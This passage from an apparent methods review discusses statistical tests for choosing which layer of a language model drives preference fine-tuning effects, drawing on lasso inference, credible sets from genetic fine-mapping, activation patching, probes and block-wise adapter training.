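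Near-ties do much less damage to the interval for layer 8's own slope. If c₈ fell by some amount while the remainder stayed fixed, c₇ would fall by r times that amount, so the lead would shrink only by a fraction 1 − r of the fall. The cut-off for c₈ is therefore at a distance of

(c₈ − c₇) / (1 − r)

below the observed slope. At r = 0.99, a lead of half a standard error puts the cut-off about seven standard errors below layer 8's slope, so the adjusted interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. With uncorrelated layers, the cut-off would be right at layer 7's slope, and a near-tie would make the interval extremely wide. High correlation thus makes it easy to show that the chosen layer predicts the outcome, and hard to show that it predicts better than its neighbour.

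### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

Sample splitting avoids the special mathematics. The analyst runs the lasso on 40 prompts and tests the chosen layer on the other 40 with an ordinary regression. The analyst can use any method to choose the layer, including cross-validation or looking at a plot, as long as the prompts are independent and the second half isn't used in the selection.

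Using half the data for each step makes the intervals about √2 (1.41) times as long and the lasso's choice less reliable. In the test case at ρ = 0.99, the lasso picks a layer other than layer 8 from 40 prompts in 88% of samples. That layer is then usually significant in the other 40 prompts, because it too predicts the outcome. In nearly three-quarters of all samples, the analyst ends up with a valid, significant test of a wrong layer. At ρ = 0.9, this happens in about a third of samples.

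The result of splitting also depends on which prompts land in which half. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) repeats the split many times and combines the results. It also uses carving, which tests on all the data but corrects for the selection made on one part. Carving gave shorter intervals than splitting only when the selection used more than half the data. For a model as small as Chaudhury's, it would be simpler to use all 80 prompts for the selection and collect another 80 for the test.

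### Simultaneous intervals

Berk and colleagues instead make every interval wide enough to stay valid however the layers were chosen, even if the selection method is undocumented. They replace the usual multiplier of about 2 standard errors with a larger number K, chosen so that the intervals for all 524,288 coefficients are correct together in 95% of samples. The noise must again be normal with equal variance.

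K has no general formula, so the analyst computes it by simulation, as *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) explains. Berk and colleagues find the simulation accurate enough for up to about 20 predictors, which covers a 16-layer model. K grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p, where p is the number of predictors, depending on how the predictors are correlated. For 16 layers and 80 prompts, K can't exceed 5.4, the multiplier from Henry Scheffé's older method. In the diabetes data, which have 10 predictors, the intervals computed with K were 1.36 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

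An analyst who commits in advance to single-layer models needs much less protection. In the test case, the multiplier falls to about 2.7 at ρ = 0.9 and 2.3 at ρ = 0.99, and layer 8's expected t-value of 4.5 is well above both. Its neighbours' t-values would also exceed the multiplier, and the analyst can report all sixteen intervals side by side to show the near-tie between these layers.

Neufeld and colleagues object that such intervals cover the true value often enough on average, but may not when the wrong candidate is selected. In their simulation, one candidate had a true value of 4 and the rest had 0. A simple simultaneous method with a 90% target covered the true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where a wrong candidate was selected. This matters less for highly correlated layers, whose true slopes are nearly equal, but is a good reason to prefer conditional methods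 when the candidates differ a lot.

### The debiased lasso

The debiased lasso aims at the full-model coefficient. It starts from the lasso's coefficient for layer 8 and adds a correction for shrinkage:

b₈ + Σᵢ zᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / Σᵢ zᵢxᵢ₈

Here ŷᵢ is the lasso's prediction for prompt i, and z is the part of layer 8's distance that the other layers don't explain. The analyst can do this for every layer, whether or not the lasso selected it, so there is no selection to correct for. Testing sixteen layers still requires a stricter threshold, however. Lee and colleagues point out that such methods need the linear model to be correct and the true coefficients to be sparse.

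Statisticians developed the debiased lasso for problems with more predictors than observations, where z has to come from another lasso. With 80 prompts and 16 layers, the analyst can compute z by ordinary least squares, and the formula reduces exactly to layer 8's coefficient in the ordinary 16-layer regression, which usually fails to detect layer 8 at both values of ρ. Using a lasso for z would reduce the variance, but only by including some of the neighbours' effects in layer 8's coefficient. The debiased lasso therefore estimates a sensible quantity but has no real advantage over ordinary regression here.

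### Adding noise before choosing

Another group of methods adds artificial noise to the outcome before the lasso is run. In randomised selection, the analyst chooses a layer using the noisy outcome, then tests it on the original outcome, adjusting the test for the selection. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020), in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals*, proved that combining this with the polyhedral method gives intervals of bounded length. Carving also gives intervals of bounded length.

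According to Neufeld and colleagues, a little noise shortens the intervals greatly. It makes the choice of layer only slightly worse. In the test case at ρ = 0.9, noise with a tenth of the original variance raises from 16% to 17% the chance that layer 7 correlates better than layer 8. However, another draw of the noise may lead to a different layer, and each selection rule needs its own derivation.

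Data thinning needs no such derivation. For each prompt, the analyst draws noise w with the same variance as the noise in y, chooses the layer using y + w, and tests it using y − w. If both noises are normal, y + w and y − w are independent, so an ordinary test on y − w is valid however the layer was chosen from y + w. The intervals are about 1.41 times as long, as with splitting into halves, but all 80 prompts contribute to both steps.

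Thinning requires the right variance for w. The standard deviation estimated from the 16-layer regression would typically be off by about 9%, which leaves a correlation of about 0.09 between the noise in the two versions. Data fission is a more general form that allows the two versions to be dependent and tests the second using its distribution given the first. It can handle some cases thinning can't, such as yes-or-no outcomes. Neufeld and colleagues warn that inference from this distribution can be surprisingly difficult and that standard software doesn't support it.

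The latest proposal needs only p-values. Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, split each p-value in two with a coin flip and a random number U between 0 and 1. In their default version, one part is √p and the other is U√p, and the coin decides which the analyst uses for selection. If the null hypothesis is true, the two parts are independent. A more powerful version tests the original p-value of the layer with the smallest selection part, and at the 5% level it always rejects the null hypothesis if that p-value is 0.0025 or less. This rule requires independent p-values, which neighbouring layers don't have, but Perry and Witten also extend their tests to dependent ones. The method could suit published work, because an author who reports sixteen single-layer p-values gives readers all the data the selection needs. To use the extension, readers would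 also need to know how the p-values depend on each other.

### What a researcher could write about layer 8

Suppose each method picked layer 8 and its test gave the result we would expect from the test case at ρ = 0.99. The researcher could then defend the following sentences.

| Method | Defensible sentence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test on the same prompts | "Layer 8 had the strongest association in this sample." |
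| Polyhedral method, penalty fixed in advance | "The lasso kept only layer 8, and its distance predicts the patch effect after adjusting for that choice." |
| Sample splitting | "We chose layer 8 on 40 prompts, and its distance predicted the patch effect on the other 40." |
| Simultaneous intervals | "Layer 8's distance predicts the patch effect, and so do the distances at the other layers." |
| Debiased lasso or full regression | "We could not tell whether layer 8 adds anything to the other fifteen layers." |
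| Randomised selection | "We chose layer 8 after adding noise, and its distance predicts the patch effect after adjusting for that choice." |
| Data thinning or fission | "We chose layer 8 on one noisy version of the outcome, and its distance predicted the other." |

None of these sentences justifies the claim that only layer 8 matters. To justify it, the researcher would have to show that the other fifteen full-model coefficients are close to zero, and a non-significant test doesn't show that. With 80 prompts at ρ = 0.99, a typical 95% interval for layer 7's coefficient extends about 2.5 in each direction, five times layer 8's true effect.

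## Reporting a range of layers instead of one

Geneticists also have to find which of many nearly identical predictors affects an outcome. People's DNA differs at millions of places, and each difference is called a genetic variant. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so if one variant raises cholesterol, dozens of variants near it will also correlate with cholesterol. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) reports that typical studies contain many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99.

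### How geneticists came to report sets

One of the earliest methods picked the genetic variant with the strongest association, as the lasso does when it keeps one layer. Li and Zhou (2025) explain in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants* that this variant is often the wrong one, either by chance or because it correlates with two variants that both matter. A later method picks the top variant, then adds any others that still improve the fit. If two variants are perfectly correlated and only one matters, this method keeps whichever it tests first, which is the wrong one half the time.

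Some researchers instead listed every variant whose correlation with the top variant exceeded a threshold. Spain and Barrett (2015) object in *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* that this ignores the size of the study, even though a larger study can separate more similar variants. A list of every layer that correlates with layer 8 at more than 0.9 would have the same flaw, because it would be about as long with 80,000 prompts as with 80.

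Many geneticists now report credible sets. A 95% credible set is a group of variants with at least a 95% probability of containing one that affects the trait. Spain and Barrett note that some sets contain a single variant and others hundreds. An older definition required the set to contain every variant that affects the trait, but Wang and colleagues argue that this requirement can't be met without strong assumptions, since finite data can't rule out a tiny effect for any variant.

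Credible sets can be small even in small studies. Wang and colleagues analysed 77,345 measurements of how cells process RNA in 87 people, about the same number as Chaudhury's prompts. Each measurement had about 600 candidate variants. Most measurements gave no usable set, but the rest gave 2,652 sets. The median set had 7 variants, and 457 sets had exactly one.

### From sixteen regressions to one set

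The simplest way to build a credible set assumes that exactly one predictor matters. For layers, the analyst gives each of the sixteen a prior probability of 1/16 and assumes that the effect comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ω. The analyst then regresses the outcome on each layer's distance separately, which gives the slopes c₁ to c₁₆. With V = σ²/n for the variance of each slope, the evidence for layer j is

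log BFⱼ = ½ log(V / (V + ω)) + ω cⱼ² / (2V(V + ω))

BFⱼ, the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the data are if layer j matters than if no layer does. *Genetic architecture of 11 organ traits derived from abdominal MRI* uses this formula for genetic variants. With equal priors, the posterior weight of layer j is its Bayes factor divided by the sum of all sixteen Bayes factors. The analyst adds layers to the set in descending order of weight until their total weight reaches 95%.

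In the one-layer test case, V is the same for every layer, so the first term cancels when we compare two layers. If the noise variance is known and the prior is wide, the log of the odds for layer 8 over layer j is n(c₈² − cⱼ²)/(2σ²). The slope is 0.5 on average for layer 8 and 0.5ρᵏ for a layer k steps away. Noise adds the same amount to both squares on average, so the expected log-odds are

(80 × 0.25 / 2) × (1 − ρ²ᵏ) = 10(1 − ρ²ᵏ)

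The table converts these expected values into odds and posterior weights.

| Layer | Odds for layer 8 over it, ρ = 0.9 | Weight, ρ = 0.9 | Odds for layer 8 over it, ρ = 0.99 | Weight, ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | 72% | – | 12% |
| 7 or 9 | 6.7 to 1 | 11% each | 1.2 to 1 | 10% each |
| 6 or 10 | 31 to 1 | 2% each | 1.5 to 1 | 8% each |
| 4 or 12 | 300 to 1 | 0.2% each | 2.2 to 1 | 6% each |
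| 16 | 3,500 to 1 | 0.02% | 4.4 to 1 | 3% |

At ρ = 0.9, layers 7 to 9 hold 93% of the weight. The set must also include layer 6 or layer 10. These two are tied, so the set has four layers if it includes one of them and five if it includes both. At ρ = 0.99, the set leaves out only layer 16. The evidence that some layer matters is still strong. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for the effect, the Bayes factor for "one of these sixteen layers" over "no layer" is about 2,500.

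Individual samples vary widely around these expected values. At ρ = 0.99, the log-odds between layers 8 and 7 have a standard deviation of about 0.63, three times their expected value of 0.2, so in about two-thirds of samples the odds for layer 8 over layer 7 are between 0.65 and 2.3. Noise also tends to make the weights more uneven, so many sets would be smaller than fifteen layers, and some would be centred on the wrong part of the network. Layer 8 still has the largest weight in only 17% of samples, but the analyst would also see how little weight the highest-weighted layer has.

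More prompts shrink the set because the expected log-odds grow in proportion to the number of prompts. If the log-odds equaled their expected values, reducing the set to layer 8 alone would take about 160 prompts at ρ = 0.9 and 1,500 at ρ = 0.99.

Outside information can also narrow the range. If patching on other prompts had made layer 8 three times as plausible as layer 7, the odds at ρ = 0.99 would rise from 1.2 to about 3.7. Most of that would come from the patching, so the analyst should also report the result with equal priors. *Exact association-test distributions for prior-informed stepwise SNP prioritization* (2026) shows the risk of relying on a prior. Its methods found more of the relevant groups of variants when the prior was accurate, but two of them performed far worse when it was misleading.

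A 95% credible set may contain the right predictor in more or fewer than 95% of repeated studies. Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020), in *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, simulated genetic studies with one relevant variant. The sets contained that variant less often than stated when the strongest association had a p-value above about 0.0001, more often than stated when it was between 0.0001 and 10⁻¹², and about as often as stated below that. In one example, a 90% set of eight variants contained the right one about 97% of the time, and four variants would have been enough to reach 90%. The cut-offs may not carry over to layers, but a set from Chaudhury's data could also miss the right layer more often than stated if the association is weak, and its strength is unknown. An analyst could check by choosing a layer, simulating outcomes from its real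 distances, and counting how often the set contains that layer.

### Several relevant layers

Wang and colleagues extend this to several effects with a model called SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects". It writes the coefficients as a sum of L parts, each with exactly one nonzero entry. The fitting works as follows:

1. Start with all L effects at zero.
2. Subtract the current estimates of the other effects from the outcome.
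3. Fit the single-effect model to what remains, and store the posterior weights and the average effect for each predictor.
4. Do this for each effect in turn, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

SuSiE gives each effect its own credible set. Suppose predictors 1 and 2 are identical, predictors 3 and 4 are identical, and predictors 1 and 4 matter. With enough data, SuSiE gives the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which these data can't narrow further. The lasso would pick one predictor from each pair, and the elastic net would keep all four.

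Repeating the steps lets SuSiE correct early mistakes. In one simulation with 1,000 variants, the variant with the strongest association had no effect but correlated with two that did. After one round, SuSiE had included that variant in a set. After ten rounds, it had two sets, of 3 and 37 variants. Each contained one of the two variants with an effect, and neither contained the one without. Similarly, a lasso could wrongly select a late layer that combines two earlier changes, and SuSiE might find the two earlier layers instead if they were different enough.

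Nearby layers are harder to tell apart. If layers 7 and 9 both have effects of 0.5 at ρ = 0.9, fitting a single effect gives expected weights of about 37% each for layers 7 and 9 and 26% for layer 8. The set {7, 8, 9} is correct, since it contains at least one relevant layer, but a reader might conclude that only one of the three matters. With layers this similar, the number of sets may not match the number of relevant layers, although Li and Zhou write that it directly reflects the number of relevant variants. At ρ = 0.99, the data are only about 1.5 times as probable under the true pair as under the best single layer, so 80 prompts aren't enough to tell whether one layer matters or two.

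If the effects of layers 7 and 9 have opposite signs, SuSiE may find nothing, because neither layer predicts much without the other. Wang and colleagues found this failure when they used SuSiE to locate sudden shifts in the average of a series, where neighbouring predictors are also highly correlated. Two shifts close together cancelled out, and the fitting procedure, which adds one effect at a time, found neither. When Wang and colleagues started the procedure from the correct answer, it kept both shifts and fitted the data much better. With sixteen layers, an analyst can avoid the problem by computing the posterior probability of each of the 65,536 subsets.

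The usual quality check also needs changing. Wang and colleagues discard any set with a purity below 0.5, where purity is the smallest absolute correlation between two of its members. This removes the sets of unrelated variants that arise when the data contain no further signal. But at ρ = 0.99, even the set of all sixteen layers has a purity of 0.86, so it would pass even if no layer had an effect. The analyst should therefore report the set together with the evidence that any layer matters.

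### Testing blocks of layers

Another approach tests groups of predictors, much as cluster stability selection counts votes for groups. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016) extended knockoffs to groups and defined the group false discovery rate, the expected share of selected groups that contain no relevant predictor. Each knockoff copy must then preserve the correlations with predictors in other groups, but can differ more from the originals in its own group. *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024) gives this as one reason groups are easier to detect than single predictors. The other is that the method no longer has to separate relevant from irrelevant predictors within a group.

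*Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (2023) compared group knockoffs with ordinary knockoffs on 200 predictors, ten of them relevant, with the same pattern of correlations as the test case at ρ = 0.9. Group knockoffs found many more of the relevant predictors, but identified only the groups containing them, not which predictors in each group were relevant.

*Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome* (Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues, 2020) introduced KnockoffZoom, which applies group knockoffs to large blocks of the genome and then to successively smaller blocks within them. The method controls the false discovery rate separately at each of seven block sizes. In data on 350,000 people, with that rate limited to 10%, it linked systolic blood pressure to 722 of the largest blocks, 297 of the next size and 95 of the next, but to none at the four finest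 levels. The researchers could therefore report regions for blood pressure without naming individual variants. Occasionally the method selects a small block but not the larger one around it. Sesia and colleagues call these blocks "floating" and note that they may be false positives. A stricter version excludes them but detects somewhat less.

The same approach for layers would be to test thirds of the network, then smaller blocks, and stop where the data no longer distinguish them. KnockoffZoom itself can't do this with so few blocks because, like knockoff+, it must make at least ten selections to report any at a 10% false discovery rate. Sesia and colleagues suspect this minimum is why it found nothing for glaucoma, where a standard method found five associations.

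An F-test, which tests whether adding a group of predictors improves an ordinary regression on the others, has no such minimum. The next table shows how often an F-test at the 5% level detects the block containing layer 8, without correcting for the number of blocks tested.

| Block tested | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen layers | 70% | 70% |
| Layers 6 to 11 | 35% | 7% |
| Layers 7 to 9 | 28% | 7% |
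| Layer 8 | 25% | 7% |

Blocks of layers help less than blocks do in genetics because the correlation between layers fades gradually. At ρ = 0.99, layers 5 and 12 together explain 97% of the variance in layer 8's distance, so the layers outside the middle third can almost replace those inside it. Most analyses would not be able to narrow the effect to anything smaller than the whole network. For a test of the whole network, the average of the sixteen distances is a better predictor than all sixteen separately, and would detect the effect in about 99% of samples at ρ = 0.99.

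The result also depends on where the block boundaries fall. If the analyst split the network between layers 8 and 9, the test of layers 1 to 8 would succeed only about 18% of the time at ρ = 0.9, because layer 9 would be just outside the block. As with clusters, the analyst has to fix the blocks before looking at the outcome, or correct for choosing them afterwards. Sesia and colleagues form their blocks from the correlations between neighbouring variants, and an analyst could likewise use the correlations between the distances.

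Credible sets don't need group boundaries chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues compared SuSiE with a method that tests a fixed hierarchy of groups from the top down. In simulations with five relevant variants, the median set had 7 variants for SuSiE and 54 for the hierarchical method. They attribute part of the difference to the hierarchy, which can make the method report a larger group than the data require. However, SuSiE relies on the same doubtful assumption of a linear model with normal, equal-variance noise, whereas KnockoffZoom needs only an accurate model of the predictors.

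### Effects spread over many layers

Credible sets also assume that only a few predictors matter. Suppose all sixteen layers had equal effects that together explained as much variance as layer 8 does in the test case. At ρ = 0.9, a single-effect model would still give the most weight to layers 8 and 9, at about 14% each, because the middle layers are the most similar to the rest of the network. The expected 95% set would be layers 3 to 14, even though the four excluded layers would matter just as much. Chaudhury's layer 8 is the ninth of sixteen, one of the two middle layers, so an effect spread evenly over the network could have produced the published result.

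Geneticists have found that spread-out effects cause errors in practice. Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, ran SuSiE on data from 366,000 people and on a subsample of 100,000 of them. Of the variants with a probability above 90% in the subsample, 15% fell below 10% in the full sample. If the model had been right, fewer than 2% of those variants should have been false. In simulations where many small effects explained three-quarters of the genetic influence on a trait, about 80% of the high-probability variants were real, instead of the expected 97%.

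SuSiE-inf addresses this by giving every variant a small random effect in addition to the few large ones. In most of the paper's simulations, it produced more accurate probabilities and found only slightly fewer of the relevant variants. With 80 prompts and highly correlated layers, an analyst would struggle to estimate how much of the effect is spread out, and so should fit the model both with and without the small effects and check whether the set of layers changes.

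A credible set can also miss the real cause if it isn't among the candidates. *Fine Mapping of Type 2 Diabetes Susceptibility Loci* lists its presence there as a basic assumption of the single-effect method. The weights add up to 100% even if no candidate is right. If behaviour depends on the direction activations move, or if response length drives the patch effects, the analyst could still get a narrow set of layers with a stated probability of 95%.

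## Where other methods place the change

Researchers have also used methods other than regression on activation distances to find the layers that fine-tuning changes. Some patch activations between the original and fine-tuned models, some train only part of the network, and others compare weights or activations directly. Their answers range from the first layer to the last, partly because they mean different things by "where".

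### What patching a whole layer does

Suppose an experimenter runs the base model and replaces its residual stream after layer k, at every token position, with the tuned model's. The later layers see nothing but that stream. The result is therefore a hybrid network, with the tuned model's layers up to k and the base model's layers after it. Let m(k) be the hybrid's average margin between preferred and rejected responses, with layers numbered 1 to 16. The patch effect is

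E(k) = m(k) − m(0)

m(0) is the base model's own margin. m(16) is nearly the tuned model's margin, because only the final step, which turns the stream into token scores, still comes from the base model. Patch effects therefore start near zero and end near the full difference between the two models' margins. If every layer contributed equally, the effects would rise in a straight line, reaching half the difference at layer 8 and their largest value at layer 16.

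The step E(k) − E(k − 1) better measures what layer k itself contributes. It is the gain from switching only that layer to its tuned version, with tuned layers below it and base layers above. The sixteen steps add up to the full difference, but their sizes depend on the direction of the patch. In the toy network, fine-tuning changed layers 1 and 2, and each direction gives a step at only one of them. Copying the tuned stream into the base model raises the answer by 0 after layer 1 and by x after layers 2 and 3, so the only step is at layer 2. Copying the base stream into the tuned model lowers the answer by x after every layer, so the only step is at layer 1.

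### Why a peak in the middle is odd

Chaudhury found large effects in the middle layers and small ones in the early and late layers. When every position is patched, a small effect at the last layer would mean that the tuned model favours the preferred responses only slightly more than the base model does. The reverse patches fit this. The one at the last layer should roughly undo the full difference between the two models, and it hardly changed the margin, nor did those at the other layers.

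The hybrid at layer 9 had a margin about 160 above the base model's. If the complete base and tuned models have similar margins, the hybrid's preference for the better responses is far stronger than the tuned model's. In that case, the patch can't simply be transferring the tuned model's preference, and something about joining tuned lower layers to base upper layers must produce the extra margin.

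The change in margin may come from a mismatch between layers. The base model's upper layers were not trained on inputs from fine-tuned layers, so the hybrid may assign lower probability to all text. If log-probability drops by c per token, the margin changes by c times the number of extra tokens in the rejected response. For example, a drop of 4 per token would change the margin by 160 on average if rejected responses were 40 tokens longer on average. Chaudhury's noise control counts against this explanation, because random noise should also make long responses less probable, but it had almost no effect on the margin.

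The other possibility is that Chaudhury patched a single position. The paper doesn't state which positions the main experiment used. A patch at the last token of the prompt can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and after the last layer it affects only the first token of the response. Late patches would then have small effects simply because few layers remain. As a rough model, suppose the difference between the two streams grows in proportion to k, and its influence on later tokens is proportional to the number of layers left, 16 − k. The effect is then proportional to k(16 − k), which peaks at layer 8 and stays above 85% of its peak from layer 5 to layer 11. This broad peak in the middle layers would appear even if tuning had changed every layer equally.

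Chaudhury seems more likely to have patched every position than just one. Chaudhury collected activations from all tokens for the low-rank experiment, and 160 is a very large effect for one position. The average margins of the two unpatched models would help settle the question. If the tuned model's margin is about 160 higher than the base model's, patches at every position should have large effects at the late layers too.

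Even a correct patching curve is weak evidence for singling out one layer. Neighbouring hybrids differ in only one layer, so their effects on the same prompt will usually be close, and the curve's highest point can move by a layer or two from sample to sample. To check whether two layers' effects differ, an analyst can compute the difference on each prompt and test whether the average difference is zero.

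### Layers where preferences are readable

Probes can also be used to locate preferences, by measuring how well each layer's activations separate preferred from rejected responses. However, a probe can succeed at layers that play no part in the behaviour. In the toy network, a probe could read x from the first slot at every depth, both in the tuned model, which outputs x, and in the base model, which always outputs 0.

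*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) probed three models after training each with six preference-tuning algorithms. Preferences were easiest to read in the early-to-middle or middle-to-late layers, and probe accuracy typically had two peaks across the layers. PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning step in RLHF) and SimPO (a relative of DPO) made preferences no easier to read. DPO and ORPO, another relative, made them harder to read in the Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 models.

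The paper suggests that DPO interferes with a preference structure that instruction tuning had already created. Whether or not that is the reason, a probe can decode preferences well at a layer where preference tuning improved nothing.

### Training one block at a time

Selective training tests whether changing certain layers is enough. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025, revised 2026) did this for DPO. They froze the model and trained small add-on matrices (adapters) in the attention components of one block of neighbouring layers. Each run made one pass through 10,000 preference pairs from the Anthropic dataset that Chaudhury sampled. They tried eight overlapping blocks in each of two models, with three random seeds per block, and measured the DPO loss on 300 held-out prompts.

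Before training, the DPO loss is ln 2, or 0.6931, because the tuned model is identical to the reference model. Adapters in all layers lowered it to 0.6546 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.6742 in Qwen2.5-7B. For each block, the table shows how much of that reduction was achieved with adapters in that block alone. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Llama-3.1-8B block (32 layers) | Share of all-layer gain | Qwen2.5-7B block (28 layers) | Share of all-layer gain |
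|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 60% | 0–8 | 7% |
| 3–13 | 90% | 3–11 | 20% |
| 6–16 | 97% | 6–14 | 45% |
| 9–19 | 91% | 9–17 | 70% |
| 11–21 | 79% | 10–18 | 85% |
| 14–24 | 53% | 13–21 | 94% |
| 17–27 | 28% | 16–24 | 64% |
| 21–31 | 30% | 19–27 | 41% |

Both models have a broad best region that includes the middle layers, but it lies earlier in Llama than in Qwen. Chen and colleagues could not separate three of the blocks in each model because their results were too close, and in Llama these three cover layers 3 to 19. This is strong evidence that depth matters, but it only narrows the best region to about half the network.

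The best blocks used roughly a third as many trainable parameters as adapters in all layers. To separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count, Chen and colleagues also trained adapters in every layer with the same total number of parameters as the middle block. These achieved 64% of the larger all-layer adapters' gain in Llama and 40% in Qwen, compared with 79% and 85% for the middle block.

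The runs were short, however. Even with adapters in every layer, training made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one in only about 60% of held-out pairs. The shares may therefore reflect how quickly each block learns, and longer training could narrow the gaps.

The loss also didn't predict which model people or other AI models would prefer. In Llama, two AI judges preferred the answers from the thinly spread adapters to those from the middle block, by 7.6 and 8.3 percentage points, although the middle block had the lower loss. The judges also preferred adapters in all layers to the block at layers 9 to 19. A blinded human comparison of 120 prompts pointed the same way but was inconclusive. Its three annotators were the authors, who read Chinese translations.

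Zhu and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, found that training near the bottom of Llama-3.1-8B works better than training near the top. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training only the bottom layer gave almost the whole gain in win rate. This seems to disagree with Chen and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different outcomes, and Chen and colleagues adapted only the attention components.

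### Which changes the tuned model relies on

Training a block alone shows what it can do when the others can't change. To find out what a fully trained model relies on, Chen and colleagues switched off some adapters in the models that had them in every layer. They divided each network into thirds and tried both removing one third's adapters and keeping only one third's.

Keeping only the middle third preserved 77% of the improvement in loss for Qwen and 65% for Llama. The first third preserved 16% and 50%, and the last third 29% and 13%. These shares add up to more than 100% for each model. Removing each third separately eliminated shares of the improvement that add up to only about 87% for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Both results suggest that the thirds can partly replace each other, so the improvement doesn't divide neatly among them.

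The quality of Llama's answers depended on a different part of the network. Removing the adapters from the first third of the layers lowered an AI judge's score by 0.46 on a five-point scale, while removing them from the middle third (layers 11 to 21) lowered it by 0.03, which is within the noise. Shifting the middle block two layers earlier, to layers 9 to 19, produced a clear drop of 0.26, although the confidence intervals for the two blocks overlap slightly.

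Shi and colleagues use layer masks to study a similar question for training on example answers. In their abstract, they report nearly 90% overlap between the important layers found with different datasets. This is the Jaccard similarity of about 0.9 described earlier, but random sets of the same size would reach about 0.60.

The matrices classed as unimportant are more informative. Each important set has 169 of the 225 weight matrices, leaving 56. A Jaccard similarity of 0.90 between two datasets' important sets means that about 47 of the 56 unimportant matrices are the same for both, where chance would give 14. The similarity of 0.70 between Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B means that about 26 are the same, also well above chance. So the method fairly consistently finds matrices whose changes the model can do without. This doesn't show that fine-tuning depends on only a few layers, because the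 cut-off makes three quarters of the matrices important by definition.

The ranking takes some training to settle. After 1% of training, the important set's similarity to the final one was only 0.69, but after 25% it was 0.91. The choice between adapters and full fine-tuning mattered more than the choice of dataset, with similarities between 0.76 and 0.86.

Shi and colleagues also froze matrices by position. In Llama 2-7B, freezing the first matrices during fine-tuning lowered the score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, from 3.98 to 3.71, while freezing the same number of last matrices gave 3.99. For this model and this kind of training, fine-tuning the last layers mattered less than fine-tuning the first.

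### Weight changes and final layers

Researchers who compare base and tuned models directly more often find the change in the last layers, as Zhao and colleagues did for supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between base and tuned activations (measured by CKA) stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64 and then fell to about 0.94. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 in the last five layers. Part of that jump may come from the activations themselves becoming much larger there.

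Zhao and colleagues' layer-swapping experiment does little to show whether fine-tuning changes the top or the middle layers more. They replaced blocks of the base model's layers with the tuned model's, and vice versa. In one comparison on OLMo2-13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003, which is about 42 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. They see a consistent pattern across datasets and models but concede that the effects are marginal.

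A large weight change isn't necessarily useful. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) compared many fine-tuned models and found that the size of the weight change best predicted the change in accuracy at layers about 60% of the way up. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that training the middle layers works best, but it has the same weakness as the lasso result. If models that change a lot at 60% depth also change a lot at 50% and 70%, we can't tell from the correlation which depth matters.

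*SPINAL* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2026) places the change from DPO in the last ten layers, typically layers 21 to 30. It computes two numbers for each layer. The first describes how the variation in activations is spread over directions. The second measures how much the next-token prediction, read from each layer using the model's output matrix, changes from one layer to the next. In five families of DPO-trained models, the first number rose and the second fell in the final layers.

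Their summary score adds up changes in only the last ten layers, so it can't show whether earlier layers changed more. A comparison across all layers of Llama 3.2 3B supports them, because the first number changed most in the late layers. That pair of models is closely related to Chaudhury's, but the comparison places the change in a different part of the network.

The second number is likely to favour late layers in any model, because a method that reads predictions has little to measure before the model has formed any. When Zhao and colleagues tried to read next-token predictions from the layers of OLMo2-32B, accuracy was below 0.05 in the first 50 layers and rose above 0.60 in the last 14.

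*SPINAL* also defines its first number, α, inconsistently. The abstract defines it as how steeply the strength of successive directions falls off, but the methods section defines it as 1 divided by that steepness. A rise in α therefore means that the activations concentrate in fewer directions under the first definition and spread over more under the second. The summary scores don't match their components either. With the stated weights, the components for the model Phi-2 give about 0.44, but the paper reports 0.779.

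In one test, Das and colleagues gave Phi-2's top layers random weights, and the pattern in the final layers largely disappeared. That would happen whatever those layers had learned, because random layers can't produce sensible predictions. Randomising an earlier block as a comparison would have made the test more useful. They state clearly that their results are correlational, and they propose patching and restricted training as causal tests. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment close to restricted training. In Llama-3.1-8B, training only layers 21 to 31 gave 30% of the gain from training all layers, the second-lowest share of the eight blocks.

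### Peaks that differ between models

*MENTIS*, which shares four authors with *SPINAL*, measures change by torsion, or how much the activations rotate from one layer to the next. As described earlier, the layer where torsion changes most differs between models, and in Llama it varied enormously from prompt to prompt. It varied much less in the other models, with standard deviations of 0.8 layers in OLMo-2-7B, 1.1 in Tülu-3-8B and 3.1 in Mistral-7B. The same measure can therefore give a stable layer in one model and an almost arbitrary one in another.

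The changes behind these peaks are small. Average torsion rose by 0.002 to 0.008, less than 1% of its baseline of about 0.97 to 0.99. Comparing a model with itself gave a difference of less than 0.0001, so the changes aren't rounding errors. Whether they affect behaviour is unknown, and *MENTIS* presents the peak layer only as a place to start patching.

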